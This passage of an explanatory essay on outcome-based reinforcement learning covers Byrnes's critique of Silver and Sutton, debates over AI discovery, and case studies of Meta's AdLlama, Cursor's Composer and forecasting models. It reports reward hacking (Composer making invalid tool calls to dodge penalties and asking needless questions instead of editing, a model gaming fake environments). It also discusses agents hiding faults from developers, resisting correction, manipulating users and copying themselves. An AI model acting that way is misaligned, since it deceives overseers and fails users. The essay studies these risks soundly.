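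The economists' advice to weaken the incentive is also harder to follow with an AI agent. A teacher on a fixed salary already knows how to teach, whereas the agent learns its job from the reward. Training it less on revenue would limit the distortion, but it would also limit the discovery of new ways to sell, which was the reason for using a measured outcome.

Silver and Sutton's best answer is to measure more, and for longer. Over several years, revenue reflects refunds, repeat customers and lawsuits, so unsuitable sales eventually reduce it. Silver and Sutton also propose combining many signals into one reward. Wang and Huang reply that the number of qualities to check grows faster than developers can add checks. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, and one with 100 tools has 4,950. Revenue falls when a bad interaction loses a sale, even if nobody thought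 to test for it, but it doesn't reflect harm that customers never notice or harm to people who aren't customers.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Steven Byrnes takes the argument much further in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton published the same month as their essay. He expects their approach, if it succeeds, to produce agents with "callous indifference" to whether people live or die, and he bases this on two kinds of failure.

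In specification gaming, which Byrnes treats as another name for reward hacking, the reward function gives reward for something its designers didn't want. In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. A fitness agent whose reward depends on a step counter could score well by strapping the counter to a paint shaker. A much more powerful agent could force its user to exercise. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

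Penalties have a similar weakness. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a post from December 2025, Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects. Refunds likewise penalise a sales agent only for the false claims that customers discover.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is right. The agents Byrnes describes choose plans using a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. Training makes this estimate accurate in familiar situations, but it can be wrong in new ones, and an inventive agent keeps meeting new ones. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though the drug would strongly trigger the brain's reward system. Some even take medication that blocks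 the pleasure, in effect editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but an AI agent that protected its learned goals in the same way would resist its developers' corrections.

One commenter thought that the post focused too much on specification gaming and too little on how an agent generalises from its rewards. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects its own generalisation errors, because it tries a plan, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate of that plan. This is close to Silver and Sutton's argument for continual learning. Byrnes makes exceptions for actions that nobody can undo, such as the agent copying itself to other computers, and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about.

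### Fixing failures as they appear

Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing a bad reward and changing it. Byrnes agrees that this works now and will keep working for some time. If the boat goes round in circles, its developers can switch it off, add rewards for passing points along the course, and train it again.

Byrnes expects the method to fail once an agent can plan around its developers' reactions. If they would shut it down if they saw a certain behaviour, a plan that hides the behaviour earns more reward than one that reveals it. Earlier, clumsier attempts at deception might warn developers, but Byrnes predicts that they would train those attempts away and conclude that they had solved the problem. Wang and Huang make a similar conjecture in economic terms, that beyond some level of capability an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it. They acknowledge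 that their argument for this is only partial.

In a reply sympathetic to Silver, one commenter suggested that developers will have time to work on the problem before any AI can take catastrophic action. On this view, alignment is a normal engineering problem and a small part of building useful AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether agents will show their faults clearly while people can still correct them, and whether developers will then fix the cause or only the symptom.

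Another commenter argued that gaming would also limit an agent's abilities. On this view, agents that learn to write papers that look good but don't work won't become brilliant researchers, so companies will have to solve specification gaming before they can build anything very dangerous. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which an owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after the money has arrived and a waiting period has passed. Papers and plans that merely look good would earn the agent no reward.

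This is a pure outcome reward, and Byrnes concedes that it would work commercially. But he thinks it would not make the agent care about its owner. He compares it to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug, which works until they can get the drug themselves. He also thinks it would fail for AI safety research, because people can't reliably tell whether a proposed solution is correct, and the agent would learn to convince them instead of solving the problem. So his objection to outcome rewards is compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that such rewards can produce very capable agents.

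### The user's satisfaction as the top-level goal

Byrnes imagines Silver and Sutton's two-level proposal as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that adjust the weights on 100 measurements, such as body mass index, profits and likes. He calls the range of possible weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that choosing among them doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every one.

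The claim that every setting of the weights is dangerous assumes that the agent can push any measurement to extremes. If the agent can only suggest exercise plans, changing the weights can help a great deal, as it did for the exhausted walker in the previous section.

If the user's feedback is the overall objective, the agent's best plan may be to manipulate the user. A strong enough agent could threaten or drug people into pressing "good". A weaker one could flatter them, or lower their expectations so that ordinary results please them. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver repeated the argument about paperclips and human distress, but added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers." Byrnes replies that a reward function can only detect signs of distress, and an agent can suppress the signs without relieving the distress.

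One commenter doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people, since its early attempts, made while it was still weak, would bring negative feedback. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program never to sacrifice its queen because losing the queen is usually bad, when strong programs find the exceptions. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chess program can try millions of sacrifices and keep learning, while a user who has been threatened once is likely to switch the agent off. The comparison fits flattery better, because an agent can try it on thousands of users and few of them will object.

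### How strong an agent the argument needs

The objections assume different levels of capability in the agent. The calculations about heavy tails apply to any selection process, including a shop owner's choices from a spreadsheet. The multitask model requires only that the agent respond to its reward. A language model can also flatter a user or mislead a customer.

Byrnes's most alarming predictions assume an agent that can foresee how its developers will respond, hide its aims from them for a long time, copy itself, gather resources and overpower its users. No agent trained on sales, engagement or similar rewards so far comes close to having all these abilities. Byrnes's agent also gets nearly all of its tendencies from reinforcement learning, whereas current agents start from models trained on human writing. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI stands for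 artificial superintelligence), Byrnes says his argument isn't about today's language models. He thinks they are mostly decent because they imitate people, who are mostly decent.

The outcome is less clear when developers gradually add more outcome-based training to a pretrained model. A commenter on that post pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language-model training, and suggested that an optimist would expect such models to keep human-like goals as they improved. Byrnes expects the influence of human text to fade. In his thought experiment, AI systems work in a sealed box for thousands of years and have to build new sciences. He argues that whether a new idea is kept has to depend on whether it achieves results. In the end, almost everything in the systems would come from that selection and very little from the original text. Neither Byrnes nor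 the commenter offers a measurement of how quickly the influence of human text would fade.

### Whether anyone can write a safe reward

Byrnes believes that some combination of reward function and training environment probably exists that would produce an agent both extremely capable and compassionate, and he is working to find it. His main evidence is the human brain, which he regards as a reinforcement learning system with built-in rewards. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that human social instincts show that rewards need not lead to ruthlessness.

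Nobody yet knows how to write down such a reward. Byrnes thinks the brain's version depends partly on what a person is thinking, so someone can feel bad about a harm that nobody else will discover. A reward based on sales, sleep or a user's reports doesn't measure the agent's thoughts. Byrnes also says there may be no workable solution, and that if so, nobody should build agents of this kind.

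## What would count as new knowledge

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that outcome rewards could produce very capable agents. Whether those agents would also make discoveries depends partly on what counts as a discovery. People who disagree about whether an AI system discovered something often agree about what the system did. A discovery must at least be both new and good, but a result can be new only to the model that produced it, and whether it is good can depend on the test.

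### Novel or good, but not both

In a 2026 speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton argued that a model trained only on examples can't make real discoveries. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks much of today's generative AI fits an old joke about a review that calls a work novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. When a model's output is good, that is usually because of the texts or images it learned from. When the output goes beyond them, nothing makes it likely to be good, and a user who wanted a fact gets a hallucination. Sutton thinks such models can still be useful, because a summary shouldn't contain anything new and a copy can be faster or cheaper than the original.

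Sutton describes discovery as having three steps. Variation produces different options, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps the ones that work so that later attempts can build on them. He finds these steps in evolution, the scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning. For example, in GRPO, the model's several answers are the variation, the checker's 1s and 0s are the evaluation, and the change in the weights is the retention. A model trained only by imitation supplies variation, since it chooses its words partly at random, but it has no step that separates good new ideas from bad ones. Sutton says that novelty disappears again if nobody recognises its value.

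Suppose a model writes 5,000 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A reader who picks one attempt without checking it has only a 0.1% chance of getting a correct proof, whereas a proof checker will find any correct ones among the 5,000. So evaluation makes an enormous difference, as Sutton argues. But the joke overstates his case, because a correct proof was already novel and good before anyone checked it, even though the model couldn't identify it.

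Sutton had put the criticism more bluntly in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people and are "not about figuring out what to do". On Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2026, he conceded that they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

### Guessing in the dark

Sutton's three steps have a long history in philosophy and psychology. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists make conjectures, try to refute them, and keep the ones that survive, rather than extracting theories from data. He wrote, "From the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same." The line opens a chapter of *Without Miracles* (1995) by Gary Cziko, whom Sutton credits. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell named the process "blind variation and selective retention" and claimed that it underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge".

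"Blind" here means without already knowing what will work, which is different from random. Campbell wrote, in a passage quoted in the web essay *Evolution Sees*, "In going beyond what is already known, one cannot but go blindly." A chemist who already knew which compound would work would have nothing left to discover. Most chemists do have some idea where to look, and Campbell counted this as wisdom that somebody had gained earlier. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* makes the same point about everyday problems: people expect something to work or fail because of their past successes and failures.

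A pretrained language model fits this picture fairly well. Human writing records many ideas that survived earlier trials, so the model's guesses start from a much narrower range than random ones would. Beyond what people have written, its guesses are blind and have to be tested. On this view, pretraining and outcome rewards are parts of the same process, in which pretraining narrows the guesses and outcome rewards test them.

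The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to make "blind" precise. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability p that the thinker would come up with it, its usefulness u, and the thinker's prior knowledge v of that usefulness. He then multiplies:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

A textbook answer has a high p and a high v, so it scores close to 0. A hallucinated drug that does nothing has a u of 0, so it scores 0 however original it is. An unlikely compound that turns out to work, with p = 0.01, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, scores 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.80. The formula roughly restates Sutton's joke in mathematical form and adds a requirement of surprise. The slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) compare the three criteria with those of US patent law, which requires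 an invention to be new, useful and not obvious.

Campbell's theory can sound true by definition, since nobody can know in advance what nobody knows. Its defenders answer that it rules out the view that people gain knowledge by passively absorbing patterns from experience. In *Machine Guessing I*, Miller similarly argues that nobody can derive a hypothesis directly from experience, so all knowledge ultimately depends on blind conjecture. In his view, people then use reason to choose among the conjectures.

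Training a neural network looks a lot like passive absorption, though, and Cziko concedes that Campbell went too far here. Backpropagation, the usual training method, uses the error to work out which way to move each weight, much as a locksmith files a blank key where the lock has marked it. It doesn't try random changes and keep the best. Cziko adds that such a network can get stuck at a poor solution and may need new random starting weights to escape, which is blind variation again. Sutton has a related complaint that today's networks get most of this variation at the start, from their random initial weights, and can later lose their ability to learn.

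Gabora (2013) rejects the theory as an account of creative work. When an artist makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standard by which the artist judges the next. The sketches therefore don't compete with one another as animals of one generation do. If she is right, training on a fixed reward leaves out part of what creative people do, which is to revise their standard as they work.

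### AlphaFold and Sutton's other exceptions

Sutton thinks that some existing AI systems are capable of true discovery. The Decoder lists six of his examples, which differ in how they learned:

| System | Examples it learned from | Trial and error in training | What checks its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Go) | Games between people | Yes | Winning or losing |
| AlphaZero (board games) | None | Yes | Winning or losing |
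| GT Sophy (simulated car racing) | None | Yes | The race |
| AlphaProof (mathematics) | Proofs by people | Yes | A proof checker |
| Claude Code (programming) | Text and code by people | Yes | Running the code |
| AlphaFold (protein structures) | Structures measured in laboratories | No | Later measurements |

AlphaFold is an exception, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has used it to argue against Sutton. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, using proteins whose shapes laboratories had already worked out. It then predicted the shapes of a great many other proteins, often very accurately. Goldberg argues that if AlphaFold makes discoveries, then a system can discover things after learning from examples. Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, instead stresses how much AlphaFold depended on knowledge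 that people had produced, and regards discovery as a human achievement.

Sutton could answer that AlphaFold's examples record what proteins do, unlike a chatbot's, which record what people say. That difference in the data is important, but his claim was about the kind of learning, which is the same in both cases. He could also say that a prediction becomes a discovery only when a laboratory confirms it. That would preserve the three steps, but a language model's guess would then also count as a discovery once a test confirmed it. AlphaFold also learned from examples to attach confidence scores to its predictions, so this kind of training can teach at least some evaluation.

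A model trained on examples can do more than repeat them. Once it has learned to add, it can give the correct sum of two long numbers that nobody has added before, though the answer won't be interesting. Much the same is true of new combinations of known facts. If one paper reports that a coating sticks to titanium and another that it kills bacteria, a model that has read both can suggest coating titanium implants with it, and the suggestion may well be correct and new. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) acknowledges that chaining known facts into a correct new one isn't very hard, and says the difficulty is finding a result that is interesting and important, which researchers judge partly by taste and fashion.

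Combinations can also behave in ways that their parts don't. Cziko's example is table salt, which is made of sodium, a metal that reacts violently with water, and chlorine, a deadly gas. He argues that because nobody can predict such properties from the parts, somebody has to try the combinations and see which ones are useful. So recombination is a good source of new ideas, and sometimes of correct ones, but they still have to be tested, as the coated implant does in a trial.

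Sutton's criticism also covers fewer systems than his general statements suggest. The Decoder notes that he is criticising "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its output while running. The language models that most people now use were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so they have been through all three steps, at least during training. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the models new answers or makes them more likely to give answers they already gave occasionally. Many of these models also check and redo their reasoning before they answer. But their weights usually stay fixed after training, so a model doesn't retain a good idea from a conversation unless somebody saves it and trains the model on it.

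The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* argues that Sutton is right about a bare model that only predicts text, but wrong if he means that systems built on such models can't discover anything. Google DeepMind's FunSearch is a good test of this distinction. In FunSearch, a language model trained on computer code writes short programs, an evaluator scores them, and a database stores the best ones and feeds some of them into later prompts. This cycle repeats about a million times without changing the model's weights. Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, examines FunSearch's work on cap sets, a problem about choosing as many points as possible with no three in a line. Only the evaluator contained any information specific to the problem. The imitation-trained model wrote every candidate, and fairly simple software scored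 them and kept the best. This supports Sutton's account of how discovery works, but it makes the model look more valuable than he suggests.

### Whether a discoverer has to understand

In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an in China struck fragments of clay figures. Archaeologists recognised them as part of a funerary complex, now known as the Terracotta Army. In 2004, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler, Farish Jenkins and their teams found the fossil *Tiktaalik* after years of searching Arctic rocks for an animal between fish and four-legged land animals. It seems natural to say that the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers didn't. One explanation is that the palaeontologists understood what they were doing.

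Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, use "cognitivist" for the view that discovery requires mental abilities of this sort. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) defends it in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* She regards discovery as an achievement that takes competence in the field and insight into one's own competence, and argues that AI doesn't yet have enough of either. There are good reasons for the view. A model can reach a right answer by relying on an accidental feature of its data, in which case its success is no reason to trust it on the next problem. And if a language model gives reasons for its answer, nobody can be sure that those reasons produced it.

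Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year PhD student, she noticed a recurring irregularity in the charts from a new radio telescope. She thought of it as "scruff" and couldn't explain it, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source turned out to be the first known pulsar. Hewish got a Nobel Prize for the discovery and she didn't, which many people consider unjust because they think she made it. Duede and Friedman conclude that a discoverer doesn't need the competence that cognitivists demand.

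The example shows only that a discoverer need not understand a finding when making it. Bell Burnell still knew the telescope's normal output well enough to see that this signal was different, and she knew to look again, which a cognitivist could fairly call competence.

Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is someone or something that reveals or closes an "epistemic gap", a gap in what people know. Bell Burnell revealed one, because existing astronomy could not account for her signal. The discovery of *Tiktaalik* closed one that biologists had already identified. The farmers did neither, because they were only digging a well, and archaeologists had to work out what the fragments meant for the history of the Qin dynasty.

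By this standard, FunSearch made a discovery when it produced a new rule for packing items into as few boxes as possible when they arrive one at a time. Mathematicians knew that better rules must exist but not what they were. Duede and Friedman say a pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it only speeds up work that people could in principle do already. This distinction is rather weak, because the packing rule is short and a person could in principle have written it. A better distinction might be that the calculator's user already has a procedure that is sure to lead to the answer, while nobody had one for finding the packing rule. In Simonton's terms, v is close to 1 for the calculator and much lower for FunSearch.

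They also imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts a protein structure that human methods couldn't determine, after which an automated process designs a hair-loss drug around it. They argue that it would be strange to deny that the structure had been discovered. It would, but the phrase "the discovery of the structure" doesn't name a discoverer, and someone who credits AlphaFold's designers could also use it.

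Scientists and theorists of science who heard the argument objected that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other researchers. Duede and Friedman accept that today's AI systems usually lack that standing. They expect this to change, but they don't suggest that AI systems should win prizes.

Much of this dispute is about who deserves the credit, which doesn't affect whether outcome-based training produces new knowledge. A better packing rule saves boxes no matter who found it. But the abilities that cognitivists value are useful to other people. As Duede and Friedman point out, a scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps colleagues decide whether to spend time and money on it. If a system produces a thousand unexplained results a day, somebody else has to work out which ones are worth pursuing.

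### A score above the record

Engineers need a definition that a computer can apply. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, write s for a candidate solution, R(s) for its reward, and r_sota for the reward of the best solution known so far ("sota" is short for "state of the art"). A discovery is the event of finding a solution for which

R(s) > r_sota

A result counts as a discovery if it earns a higher reward than the best known result, and the larger the difference, the more significant the discovery. One task is to write fast programs for graphics chips, with a reward of 1 divided by the running time. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 is a discovery.

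This goal differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward. Suppose the reward is 2,000 divided by the running time, so that the record scores 1, and two models each write 1,000 programs (the numbers are invented):

| Model | What it writes | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1,000 programs that take 2,000 microseconds | 1 | 1 |
| Erratic | 999 that don't work and one that takes 1,900 | 0.001 | 1.053 |

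Ordinary training would favour the reliable model by a wide margin, even though only the erratic one has discovered anything. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore weight each attempt by e^(βR), where a larger β gives the best attempts a greater share of the weight. With β at 50, the 1,900-microsecond program gets about 14 times the weight of one that equals the record, although its reward is only 5% higher.

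They limit themselves to problems with continuous rewards, where partial success earns some reward. Cziko explains why this helps by comparing two searches. A thief who tries four-digit codes on a stolen bank card learns from a wrong guess only to rule out that code. A farmer who varies the amount of fertiliser learns from every harvest whether to use more or less.

One advantage of this definition is that anyone with the scoring program can check a claim without having to settle what understanding is. Another is that a model gets no credit for remembering a published solution, because its solution is compared with the best one known to anyone.

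A record-beating result is only as reliable as the reward used to measure it. If a laboratory tests 1,000 alloys that are exactly as strong as the record holder, using an instrument that is equally likely to read too high or too low, about 500 will appear to beat the record. A proof checker or a count of boxes avoids this kind of measurement error.

The definition also leaves out how a system reached its answer. Duede compares ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. A computer can add the numbers one by one and get the same total. Both methods earn the same reward, but Gauss's reveals a pattern that works for other sums.

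A reward for fitting one experiment can also give full marks to two different whole theories. The slides on blind variation mention the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result by changing the concepts of space and time, and it led to many other results.

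The definition doesn't cover new questions, because the reward comes from the description of the problem. Bell Burnell's signal, for example, didn't beat a record on any existing scale. Khosrowi (2026) observes in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that machine learning mostly searches spaces whose goals people have set. An agent could in principle earn reward for proposing good questions, but someone would first have to specify how to score a question without knowing where it leads.

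### Three tests

No single definition covers all of this, so it helps to ask separately whether a result is new to the model, new to the world and explanatory. The answers can differ, as some invented cases show:

| Result | New to the model | New to the world | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game-playing program works out an opening that experts already use | Yes | No | No |
| A base model, at its first attempt, correctly joins two published facts that nobody had joined | No | Yes | Perhaps |
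| Training produces a record-breaking program that nobody can explain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training produces a proof whose method also solves other problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A result is new to the model if the base model would almost never have produced it. Researchers can test this by sampling the base model repeatedly on the same problem, but their conclusion depends on how many samples they take. An answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples and is almost certain to appear in 100,000.

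A result is new to the world only if nobody has found it before and it passes a stated test, such as verification by a proof checker, confirmation by a laboratory measurement or a score above the record. Checking that nobody has found it before takes a thorough search of the literature, including obscure papers that may have been in the model's pretraining data but that its users have never read.

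An explanatory result comes with an idea that people can use elsewhere. RAND describes it as one that makes a person say "I get it now" and build further insights on it. One way to test this is to give the explanation to people who haven't seen the system's other work and see whether it helps them solve a related problem. Training on outcomes rewards explanations only indirectly, when a general idea the agent has found helps it do better at later tasks. If the agent is rewarded for its best score on a single problem, a trick that works once gets just as much reward.

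## Whether slow and noisy outcomes can train a model: clicks, code edits and forecasts

An outcome reward must carry enough information to learn from before it can lead an agent to a discovery or mislead it. A click carries far less information than a proof checker's verdict, because most people scroll past even a good ad, and some of those who click would have clicked on a worse one. Developers have still trained language models on clicks, on what programmers do with suggested code, and on whether predicted events happened, and at least one company has used sales.

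### Clicks on Facebook ads

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other wordings for an ad that an advertiser has written. The advertiser picks which ones to run, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best performers more often. Meta first trained the model behind the tool only to imitate ads rewritten by contractors or by a larger language model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained it on click-through rates (the share of views that lead to a click) to produce a model called AdLlama.

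An ad's click-through rate depends on its picture, product and audience as well as its text. To isolate the text, Jiang and colleagues used records from an older tool, with which advertisers tested several human-written texts and kept everything else the same. From these they formed about 7 million pairs of texts, each text with at least 2,000 views, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the better. They then fitted a reward model that gives each text a score, r, so that

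probability that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. The team also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

Next they trained the language model against these scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO. The aim was to maximise the average of

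reward model's score − β × KL divergence − α × length in tokens

The length penalty countered the model's tendency to write longer and longer ads. Even with both penalties, after a certain number of steps the click-based score kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team attributed this to reward hacking. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare a small number of ads.

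From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Over the 10 weeks, AdLlama raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which may account for part of the gain, since the delivery system had more texts to choose from.

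### How much noise a click carries

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, the advertiser's real goal. They used clicks because purchases are so sparse that the purchase rate is far noisier. A standard formula shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an advertiser needs roughly

views per version = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

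where p is the share of views that lead to the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1% and a better text raises it by 6.7%, to 1.067%. Then d is 0.00067, and each version needs about 350,000 views.

| Outcome | Share of views | Views per version to detect a 6.7% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Click, at the rate in Meta's trial | 3.1% | 110,000 |
| Click, at the illustrative rate | 1% | 350,000 |
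| Purchase, if one in 50 of those clicks leads to one | 0.02% | 17 million |

A bookshop whose ads get 2,000 views a month per version would need more than 14 years to settle the middle case.

Training doesn't require this much certainty about every text. If two texts get 2,000 views each at Meta's click rate and one is truly 6.7% better, the better one gets more clicks about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. One such comparison is weak evidence, but 7 million of them can show which features of a text tend to attract clicks. The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, but that is less poor than it seems. When luck decides many of the winners, even a model that always picked the better text would often be marked wrong.

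Luck averages out over millions of pairs, but the reward model's systematic mistakes do not. If it wrongly gave higher scores to ads with exclamation marks, for example, PPO would train AdLlama to use more of them. Training could not correct such mistakes because it used one fixed collection of ads written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's own ads back into training, so that it could try new kinds of ad and learn from how they performed.

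### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains on reactions to its models' own output. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

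0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays only when p is above 25%. In this way the model learns when to hold back, although nobody tells it the chance of acceptance.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version of the model and collect the data for the next update. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. These are Cursor's own figures, and an accepted suggestion isn't necessarily good code.

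In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its agent for larger coding jobs, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor says it can release a new version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. The speed matters because the rewards then reflect the current model's behavior rather than an older version's. Each update still needs a large batch because the reward is noisy.

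In Cursor's A/B test, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the main reinforcement learning runs as taking place in simulated coding sessions built to resemble real ones, so real users provide only part of Composer's training.

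### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Cursor doesn't explain how it noticed the problem.

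Part of the reward also came from Composer's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0 (the numbers are invented). An edit with a 40% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking earns more. Tab's reward works in the same way, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, whereas an agent that keeps asking and never edits is useless. Cursor's monitoring showed Composer's editing rate falling steeply, and the company changed the reward to stabilise it.

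Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report". Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, lends this some support in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, where he says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and tries tricks there to get more reward. Training in the real product removes the gap between the training environment and real use.

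Neither of Cursor's examples shows a user exposing a hack, though. The company's own monitoring caught the excess of questions. The broken tool calls worked as a hack because Cursor's data processing threw away the cases in which users were most likely to be unhappy. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in dispute. Users may complain about a pointless question, but they can't complain about a security flaw they haven't seen, and a bad edit that nobody reads stays in the codebase just as a good one does. So far, Cursor's fixes are the kind that Byrnes expects to work while agents are too weak to hide their faults.

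### Forecasts scored by events

A model can distort clicks and edits because they depend on what it does. It can seldom influence an election or a court ruling by predicting it, and it can't influence an event that is already over. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model gave probabilities for 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

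reward = −(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event's true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. A model therefore gets the highest average reward by forecasting the true probability.

Forecasting also avoids much of the delay. Developers can use events that took place after the model's pretraining data ended, because the outcomes are already known but weren't in that data. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because a second pass taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

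A developer can also score any number of forecasts against a single event, whereas a shop has to split its customers among the listings it compares. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing forecasts of the same event made with the same information reduces the noise from the outcome, since a surprising result affects them all.

GRPO's standard form handles the remaining luck badly. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, one of 90% and one of 100%:

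| Result | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | Advantage of 100%, group mean subtracted | The same, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (90% of the time) | −0.01 | 0 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (10% of the time) | −0.81 | −1 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Subtracting the mean still slightly favours the honest forecast, but dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare large loss count no more than a common small gain, which teaches the model to be overconfident. Turtel and colleagues found that with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The version without the division sometimes switched into Chinese or wrote gibberish, so they added penalties for both. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *AlphaBet* that when a question has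 several possible answers, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another.

With these repairs, training improves forecasts considerably. Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. Their most accurate version, which combined seven forecasts for each question, scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the starting model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The market's prices were more accurate than all three, at 0.151. In *Future-as-Label*, training cut a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 0.247 to 0.179 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters.

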